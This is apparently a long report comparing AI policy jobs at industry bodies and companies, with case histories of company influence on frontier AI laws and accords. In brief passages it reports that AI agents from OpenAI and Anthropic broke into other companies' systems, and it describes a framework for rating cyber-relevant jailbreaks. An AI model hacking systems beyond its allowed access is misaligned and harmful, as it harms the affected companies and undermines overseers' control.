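The senior post is the Frontier Model Forum's *Head of AI Safety*, who chooses the workshops, chairs working groups and pushes experts towards a shared view of threats, tests and safeguards. The head also represents the Forum to outsiders and helps plan its strategy. The Forum has advertised two matching security jobs, *Head of AI Security* and *AI Security Manager*, and an *Operations Manager* to look after finances, contractors and events.

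The Forum asks for strong writing in both safety posts, which only about half of the company advertisements mention. It would like the manager to have a master's degree or other advanced training in science or computational social science, and the head to have a PhD or another advanced degree. Experience with safety evaluations is an advantage for both posts. It does not ask for a set number of years' experience, a security clearance or government contacts for either. The manager's job is therefore more realistic for a young researcher than any of the fifteen company posts.

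Vacancies at the Forum are hard to find. Frontier Model Forum's *Careers* listed no open roles in March 2026, though it still invited people to send a CV. The 80,000 Hours job board, which lists dozens of roles at the frontier companies, showed none at the Forum in June.

The Partnership has a wider range of jobs than the Forum, though it also describes its staff as a small team, with expertise in bringing different groups together and in the social effects of AI. Stephanie Ifayemi founded its policy department only in 2022. Jacob Pratt, who leads on policy impact and Europe, works with researchers and companies on defining AI risks, ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy, and AI's effects on jobs. The older staff list also includes research fellows, a senior research associate and communications managers. The Partnership's 2026 website lists programmes on labour and the economy, AI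 and human connection, inclusive research, public policy and AI safety. Someone with a background in sociology or employment policy would probably fit better there than at the Forum.

Neither of the Frontier Model Forum's two safety job advertisements gives a salary. The closest available comparison is the World Economic Forum, which also brings companies and governments together. It advertised a San Francisco job, *Lead, Frontier AI Systems*, at $140,000 to $160,000. The midpoint of that range is about 57% of the median for the company posts and well below the midpoint for even the lowest-paid of them. One advertisement from a different employer is weak evidence about pay at the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum. Non-profits have no shares to give their staff, so the gap in total pay is probably wider than the gap in salary.

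### Compared with a company job

While a company's public policy staff argue for its position, staff at the Partnership or the Forum have to find one that several organisations can accept. That takes patience and a willingness to publish something weaker than they would have written themselves. They may find it easier than company staff to move into government or to an independent evaluator later, because their pay doesn't include shares in an AI company.

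Neither the Partnership on AI nor the Frontier Model Forum can approve or delay a model's launch. Forum staff usually can't see how a company such as Anthropic decided to release a model, as its own employees can, but they can compare the practices of six companies, at least as far as those companies describe them. Partnership staff are further from the models and meet a wider range of people, including academics, charities and media organisations.

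Staff at a trade association such as TechNet may spend a legislative session trying to amend or defeat a bill that would cost their members money. The Forum has the same tax status as most trade associations, which would allow it to lobby, but it says it doesn't. It does answer official requests for comment, and it gave evidence to a House subcommittee on AI security in June 2026, but US law doesn't generally count either activity as lobbying. The Partnership says it is neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. Applicants would learn more about writing testing standards at the Forum than at a trade association, but less about getting votes for a bill.

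### Have companies or governments used the guidance?

The best evidence that organizations adopt the Partnership's guidance comes from its work on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. In February 2023 the Partnership launched a framework for making and sharing such material responsibly. OpenAI, Adobe, the BBC and TikTok were among its first backers, and backers have written case studies of how they apply it. Membership alone doesn't require this, though the organizations chose what to report about themselves.

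Members of the Forum have clearly used its information-sharing agreement, but it is harder to tell whether its technical reports changed what companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frontier AI frameworks when the Forum released its first brief on what one should contain, in November 2024. The Forum was comparing and explaining work its members had pioneered, though its annual report credits it with "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". Its explanations are still useful to a company writing its first framework, or to an official who wants to know what is normal in the industry.

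The Forum's latest project may be a better test. In late 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A common score would help companies fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. Executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised the framework in the announcement, but none committed their company to using it, and the announcement has no statement from Meta. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

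There is less evidence that either body has influenced governments. The Forum has published five responses to US government requests or drafts, on subjects including biological models, the misuse of AI and the security of AI agents. Officials chose these subjects, so responding is a weaker form of influence than setting the agenda. The Forum's annual report names no law or government standard that uses its wording, though the Forum would have every reason to mention one. The Partnership sent the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examples of its work in August 2021, when the agency was preparing its guidance on AI risk. They included a database of AI incidents, according to the wiki article *Partnership on AI*. This shows that the agency consulted the Partnership early, but not that the examples changed the guidance.

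Both bodies may have undocumented influence. For example, an official might read a Forum report and then ask a company better questions. But supporters of these jobs can't assume such effects without evidence, and so far there is more evidence that the two bodies participate in policymaking than that they change policy.

### The 2026 talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the Forum's founders, began planning a new standards body. The idea came from Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who in July called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that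 the companies were already in talks when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in AI development on September 12. Three days later OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the talks had been going on for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

The companies tentatively call the new body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority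 for Frontier AI* (2026). FINRA, however, works under a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel its members. The AI companies have not said what powers their body would have.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted the federal government to be involved. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to Li (2026), in Wallstreetcn's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

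Competitors and regulators are suspicious of the plan. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Lehane thought the companies didn't need an exemption. The Forum's information-sharing agreement is some evidence for his view, because competitors have exchanged safety information under it since 2025 without an exemption. But agreeing to slow down or hold back products would raise much harder legal questions.

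Three of the Forum's six members chose to plan a separate body for safety standards, even though supporting the development of such standards is already part of the Forum's mission. One likely reason is that the Forum works by consensus and has no power to enforce anything. Another may be that Meta has a seat on the Forum's board, and Zuckerberg opposed the federal version of the plan. Li reports that the new body isn't expected to assess Meta's models in its first round. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body.

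The Forum hasn't become redundant, however. It published its jailbreak framework after the talks became public, and the executives who praised it include three from the companies planning the new authority. The Forum could handle confidential warnings and technical methods while the authority certifies auditors. The Partnership has no reported role in the talks, and a standards body run by three companies would give charities and academics less of a voice than they have on the Partnership's board.

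Companies have also made commitments directly to governments. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Nvidia have signed an AI accord with the White House. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to put minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google or Meta, signed the Paris call, an international declaration that commits them to allow some independent testing (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). On December 4, executives from several frontier companies attended the launch of a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. Anthropic sent Liam Booth-Smith, its regional policy leader, according to The National's *King Charles leads push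 against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In 2026, senior policy staff at the companies had access to negotiations in which staff at the two industry bodies had no visible part. This is an advantage of company jobs for anyone who wants to be close to such decisions, but it applies mainly to people as senior as Lehane. Even then, chief executives made the most important proposals themselves.

If the new authority opens, it will need people to write rules on incident reporting and decide who may audit frontier companies. That work would be closer to regulation than most of what the Partnership or the Forum does. Candidates under discussion for its top posts include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, though the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

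## Cases where company policy work met the making of rules

Technology companies have changed several early rules for AI. A California senator credited Anthropic with changes to one of his bills, and official records show that lawmakers weakened his next bill to satisfy its opponents. But the public record rarely shows who inside a company was responsible for a change.

### What a match between a proposal and a law can show

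A case history of company influence on a rule needs the company's proposal, its date, the final text and a search for other explanations. Suppose that in March a company asks a state senator to give developers 15 days to report an incident instead of three, and in June she changes the bill to 15 days. If nobody else wanted the change, and she says she made it to meet the company's objection, the company very probably had influence. If the governor, two trade associations and a rival had all asked for 15 days, or another state's law already used that figure, the match is only weak evidence that the company had influence.

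Even a convincing match shows only that the company had influence. Its policy team may have played little part if, for example, the chief executive called the governor directly. Even if the team did win the change, any one member may have made no difference, because a colleague or the runner-up for the job might have won it too. Evidence about individuals would have to come from drafts, emails or people who were at the meetings, and companies and legislatures usually keep such evidence private.

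The table grades the public evidence for each of the three claims. "Strong" means that a lawmaker or an official document connects the rule to the company or its industry. "Moderate" means that the proposal came first and the rule resembles it, but other explanations are plausible. "Weak" means that the evidence is timing, a name on a document or the word of someone with an interest in the matter.

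| Case | The company or industry | Its policy team | One policy employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and publication norms, 2019 | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Safety frameworks becoming law, from 2023 | Strong | Weak | None |
| EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Altman's licensing proposal, 2023 | Weak | None | None |
| SB 1047, amendments, 2024 | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| SB 1047, veto, 2024 | Weak | Weak | None |
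| SB 53, 2025 | Strong for the industry, weak for OpenAI alone | Weak | Weak |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Strong for the industry, weak for OpenAI alone | Weak | Weak |
| Illinois audit law, 2026 | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| White House accord, 2026 | Moderate | Weak | None |

No case gets beyond "weak" in the last column.

### GPT-2's staged release, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable English. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. In what it called a staged release, OpenAI followed with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

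Policy staff were clearly involved. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage co-wrote the announcement, and another policy researcher, Irene Solaiman, is listed first on OpenAI's follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Few other cases have policy employees' names on the main documents. But technical researchers and executives were authors too, and a list of authors doesn't show who first suggested holding the model back. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less.

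The release also started an argument about norms for publishing AI research. The Partnership on AI issued recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. Its 2023 guidance advised frontier developers to begin with staged releases, much as OpenAI had done four years earlier.

The effect on what developers did is less certain. Two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original, and Meta later regularly published large models. Companies that held models back also had a commercial reason, since they can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, in 2020.

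### Safety frameworks, from company policy to law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

The order of publication fits the view that Anthropic set an example for its competitors, but the British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic had outside help with the first framework from the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became the independent evaluator METR.

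Governments then began to adopt the idea of a safety framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. In Europe, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to help developers comply with the AI Act. The version published in July 2025 commits developers of the most capable models to write a safety and security framework. Companies can choose whether to sign, and Meta refused.

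California's SB 53 provides the clearest evidence that lawmakers borrowed from company policy. In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". According to a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments".

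SB 53 also matches company policy in content. It requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that go with them, and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with all three. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

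Lawmakers found some developers' reports inconsistent and insufficient, so they required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Those that don't now face a fine.

This is strong evidence that company practice became law, as supporters of early influence predict, but much weaker evidence that people in policy jobs were responsible. Safety researchers and executives had a large part in the first frameworks, which the companies published under their own names, and nothing in the statute connects a clause to a person. An employee who drafted a threshold in 2023 may have influenced the law of three jurisdictions, but outsiders can't tell which employee, or whether METR's staff deserve more of the credit.

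### OpenAI in Brussels and Washington, 2023

While the European Parliament was preparing its version of the AI Act, OpenAI wanted to keep general-purpose models out of the "high-risk" category, which carries the heaviest duties. In September 2022 it gave EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported in June 2023 that the text Parliament had just approved included several changes OpenAI had wanted. Parliament left out a proposal to treat a system as high-risk if people might mistake the text or images it produced for human work.

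OpenAI's proposal came before Parliament's text and matches it, so OpenAI may well have had some influence. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, and Parliament's text was only a negotiating position. Later in 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models underlying AI products, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final law regulated general-purpose models as a category of their own, with extra duties for the most powerful, instead of giving them the label OpenAI had objected to.

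The paper was the kind of document a policy team writes, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was lobbying European leaders in person at the same time, so outsiders can't separate its effect from his. In May 2023 he suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then said it had no plans to go.

That month, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license companies that develop the most powerful models. Lapowsky reported that Anna Makanju, who then led OpenAI's policy work, sat behind Altman. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan for an AI law that included licensing by an independent body.

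This looks like agenda-setting, because the same senators later took up the licensing proposal. But other witnesses and academics were also calling for licences, and Congress never passed the plan. Makanju sat behind Altman, but that doesn't show whether licensing was her idea, his or someone else's.

Altman later dropped the licensing proposal. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for federal pre-emption, a federal rule that overrides state laws. It proposed a voluntary arrangement with a single "front door" to the federal government, according to Fortune (2025). Chris Lehane, Makanju's successor, told Insurance Journal (2025) that companies whose models the government reviewed could get protection from state rules in return. An employee who joined in 2023 to work on licensing would have seen the company ask for nearly the opposite two years later.

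### SB 1047 and the governor's veto, 2024

SB 1047, Wiener's first attempt at a frontier AI law, was much stricter than SB 53. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut it down, and an outside auditor would have checked their compliance. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death or serious damage, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which compares the two bills.

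In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company wanted the state to focus on holding companies liable after a catastrophe rather than enforcing safety rules beforehand, and wanted him to drop a planned regulatory agency. In August Wiener dropped the agency, leaving a smaller board, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He said he had accepted some but not all of Anthropic's proposals and had addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

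Wiener's statement is the best evidence in any of these cases that one named company changed a bill. There is also reasonable evidence that a policy team influenced the bill, because the July letter came from Anthropic's state policy staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. He later told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about the bill, because precise testing rules could quickly go out of date.

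OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that Congress should deal with the subject, although some of its own employees supported the bill. Wiener replied that he would prefer that Congress did but doubted it would act, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. OpenAI also reportedly paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices. Lehane was new to his policy post at the time, and OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed the bill before he took over.

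Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as OpenAI wanted, but for different reasons. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. He also rejected the view that California had no role, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

Newsom's objection about size is closer to the position of the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. In a 2025 letter, they restated their position on SB 1047 that small developers can build risky models. A governor may choose the reasons that sound best, so the veto message doesn't rule out OpenAI's influence. But Google, Meta, investors and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, so it is hard to argue that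 OpenAI's opposition, let alone the work of anyone on its policy team, decided the outcome.

### SB 53 compared with the companies' letters, 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Its three leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the leader from Carnegie, joined Anthropic only later. The group recommended transparency about risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener built SB 53 around the group's report, so much of the law's general design came from the experts.

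The expert group's advice doesn't explain the late changes to the bill. The Assembly committee listed 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill since its previous hearing, and wrote that they did so "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also deleted independent audits, which would have started in 2030. The expert group had emphasised independent evaluation, so pressure from the bill's opponents explains the deletion of audits much better than the group's advice does.

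The opponents on record were mostly trade associations. The committee's lists of supporters and opponents include Anthropic as a supporter but don't include OpenAI, Google or Meta. A company can lobby without registering a position, and OpenAI had written to the governor. In that letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

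The table compares some of the requests with the law that Newsom signed on September 29, 2025.

| Request | Who made it | The enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the EU code or a federal safety agreement as compliance | OpenAI, August 11 | Allows a federal substitute for incident reporting only, and only if the state approves it as equally strict |
| Exempt smaller developers | OpenAI, August 11 | Reserves the strictest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
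| Set duties by a model's risk, not its developer's size | Three business groups, September | Keeps the revenue threshold |
| Allow at least 60 days to correct a violation | Three business groups, September | Contains no such period |
| Require more detail about tests and safeguards | Anthropic, September 8, as a later improvement | Leaves the detail largely to developers |
| Let regulators update the rules | Anthropic, September 8, as a later improvement | Lets a state agency recommend new definitions to lawmakers |

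OpenAI got only a small part of its main request. Signing the European code doesn't satisfy SB 53, and an agreement with a federal agency doesn't excuse a developer from publishing a framework. The exemption for smaller companies is closer to what OpenAI's letter asked for, but start-ups and their investors had wanted one since SB 1047, and Anthropic also approved of it.

The September requests came after lawmakers printed their last major amendments on September 5, so they mostly show what each side had failed to get by then. The business groups had been writing since July, and in September they thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements". Anthropic endorsed the bill after lawmakers had weakened it, so the endorsement may have affected the bill's chances of passing more than its wording.

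The public probably won't find out who proposed each amendment. The San Francisco Public Press asked for records of Wiener's contacts with the industry while he was rewriting the bill. Wiener didn't respond, and the Legislature refused, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. Letters like Lehane's are public only because the company chose to publish them.

In a late change to SB 53, lawmakers narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, in most cases death or injury. Within a year, in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. SB 53 did not cover the incident, and Wiener called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI asked California to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its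 AI safety laws*). The incidents are the obvious explanation for the request, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*) also linked the two. Staff may have argued for the expansion, but no public evidence shows that they did.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 despite opposition from industry groups such as NetChoice. The groups then lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). A New York governor can make her signature conditional on changes, which she negotiates privately with the bill's sponsors.

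In December Hochul crossed out the whole bill and proposed text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) and Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the sponsors got back a few stricter terms. The most important gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days.

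The rest of the bill became much weaker. The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from California were about 95% the same as the California text. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The new text omitted the original bill's ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's draft also replaced the required safety "protocol" with a "framework" describing a developer's general approach, according to The American Prospect.

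A few words changed the purpose of the bill's rule on stolen model weights. The original bill required a developer to report a theft within 72 hours even if nobody had yet been harmed, so that officials might act before the thief used the model. The amended version, like California's, requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, when it is too late to prevent that harm.

The two texts match because Hochul copied California's law. Company influence could explain why she chose to copy it. The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. He also described heavy pressure during the negotiations from venture capitalists, naming the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and from industry groups that flooded New Yorkers with advertisements and text messages. His account is good evidence of industry pressure, but Hochul also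 had an ordinary reason to copy California, since matching laws are easier for companies to follow. Newsom had also presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

When Hochul signed the act, the sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), called it a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". It did not mention the rewrite they had agreed to. Politicians have reasons to understate a company's influence on laws they sponsored, and lobbyists have reasons to overstate it.

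### OpenAI's campaign for matching state laws

OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws, but Congress did not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump later ordered officials to challenge state laws he considered too burdensome. But by June 2026 the White House had given no sign of taking a state to court, and states were introducing more AI bills than the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

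Lehane turned instead to his plan for matching laws in the large states, which he called "reverse federalism". He told Politico in May 2026 that the plan had already succeeded in California and New York (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). He credited much of that success to work with the governors, who he said were sensitive to losing their share of the AI economy.

Lehane is the closest case to a named policy employee changing a law. He signed the letter to Newsom, led the campaign and claims credit for some of the results. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53 and often opposes OpenAI, agrees that the company weakened both laws. Curi also reported that OpenAI had influenced them. Newsom's office denied that any one party had steered his decisions and called the suggestion a "slap in the face" to the many people who had worked on the law. Hochul's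 office did not comment.

All of them have an interest in the answer. A lobbyist looks better if he wins, an advocacy group can use a powerful opponent to rally its supporters, and a governor wants to look independent. Agreement between two opponents is still some evidence, and OpenAI probably did have some influence on both laws. But the California law does not include the one distinctive demand in Lehane's letter, compliance through the European code. Much of the industry wanted the weaker penalties and the lack of audits.

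California, New York and Illinois all let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). This resembles what OpenAI asked for in August 2025, but states commonly prepare for a federal law this way, and the later states could have copied California.

Illinois is the most interesting test of the strategy because its law, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires independent audits. OpenAI endorsed the bill in May. Calvin had expected the company to argue for the California version without audits, and he thought the endorsement looked like a deliberate reset. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published in July, lists independent audits among the essential parts of a national standard.

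OpenAI's endorsement doesn't show that the company put the audits in the bill. Illinois lawmakers had built on the laws in California and New York, and audits had been in both SB 1047 and the early versions of SB 53. OpenAI may have decided that one audit rule in several states was better than an unpredictable fight in each. Or someone on its policy team may have persuaded the executives that audits were a good idea. Applicants might hope to have that kind of influence, but nobody has published evidence that this happened.

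OpenAI also negotiated over Adam's Law, a 2026 California chatbot law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, treats the negotiation as a sign of the company's new approach. The political setting differed from that of SB 53, because a named victim and grieving parents put far more pressure on a company than a possible catastrophe does.

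### Anthropic's disputes with the federal government, 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with both the military and military contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

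The dispute was about product policy. Anthropic's rules had force because the company kept them despite considerable harm to itself, but they did not bind the government, which could punish the company and buy from its competitors. Amodei defended the restrictions publicly, and a decision that large is up to a chief executive. Policy staff may have written the original rules, but they couldn't have held to them without his support.

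The second dispute concerned the export-control order that stopped Anthropic from selling two of its top models to foreigners. The restrictions lasted from June 12 to July 1, according to Lawfare. The Trump administration used existing powers, so a policy team had no bill to amend or committee to persuade.

Nobody can count the end of the restrictions as a success for Anthropic's government affairs staff without knowing why officials changed their minds. The officials may have responded to the company, its customers, new safeguards or their own second thoughts.

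These disputes are useful to study because histories of lobbying tend to focus on companies that got what they wanted. Anthropic had a well-regarded policy team and had just helped pass a frontier AI law in California, but it couldn't prevent either order. A company's influence on state lawmakers may not help it much with a hostile federal department.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. It commits each company to four layers of checks, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*:

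1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, including in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and that keep AI systems from hacking by accident.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and no one can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the meeting but did not sign.

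Much of the accord resembles what the companies already did or had recently requested. Their safety frameworks provided for internal controls, and OpenAI had called for independent audits in July. The accord's four layers don't include reporting incidents to the government or publishing risk assessments, both of which SB 53 requires. This fits the view that the companies helped set terms they could accept. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed an earlier plan for a public-private standards body, but both signed this weaker arrangement.

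The timing has another plausible explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked other companies, and the White House needed a response that wouldn't slow the industry down. Officials could have written the four layers themselves, since large companies have long used similar ones to control financial risk.

Almost everyone who publicly represented the accord was a chief executive. Policy staff probably exchanged drafts beforehand, as they do before most such ceremonies, but no drafts are public. Their work should be easier to see from now on. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could later become law, and someone at each company will have to describe its controls and specify what an auditor may inspect.

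## What lobbying and campaign-spending records show

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Companies have to report this spending whether or not journalists cover it, so the records are less selective than case histories. However, they don't show what the spending achieved.

### What companies have to disclose

A company that lobbies the US federal government files a report every three months under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. It must disclose its total spending to the nearest $10,000, the subjects and bills it lobbied on, the parts of government it contacted, and the names of the employees who lobbied. It can leave out which side it took, which officials it met and how much it spent on each subject.

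Some companies give much more detail than others. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names more than a dozen bills. It also lists military procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use, the subjects of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 has only the words "Artificial intelligence, copyright" under one of its three headings.

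Even a detailed list of lobbying subjects doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes. OpenAI's subjects for the third quarter of 2026 included antitrust protection for companies that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). The filing doesn't show whether OpenAI was asking for this protection, which Chris Lehane has said companies don't need.

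Most policy staff never appear in these reports. The law counts employees as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least a fifth of their time on lobbying. OpenAI named four people for the last quarter of 2025, and Lehane was not one of them. Research counts as lobbying only when staff do it to support a contact with an official, so the totals mostly exclude published papers and public events.

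The federal figures also leave out state and local lobbying (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*). This is a serious gap, because the main American laws on frontier AI come from California, New York and Illinois. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in Illinois, and the federal totals exclude what they spent there.

In the European Union, companies report their annual spending to a transparency register in bands instead of exact sums. The campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory added up the lowest figure in nearly every band. Their total for the technology industry was €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023, according to taz's *Stark steigende Lobbyausgaben*. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, and Microsoft spent €7 million. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, more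 than the 720 members of the European Parliament. The register covers some work that the American reports leave out, such as position papers and events, but the bands can hide a large change in one company's spending.

### Spending by five companies

The table gives federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. Anthropic's annual totals are sums of the quarterly filings that the website Legilist compiles. Most of the other annual figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2024 figures from this source are approximate, calculated from its 2025 totals and percentage changes. For 2023, the table has only third-quarter figures for four of the companies, from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The 2026 figures come from Munis, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech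 Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and, for Meta's latest quarter, Ashley Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
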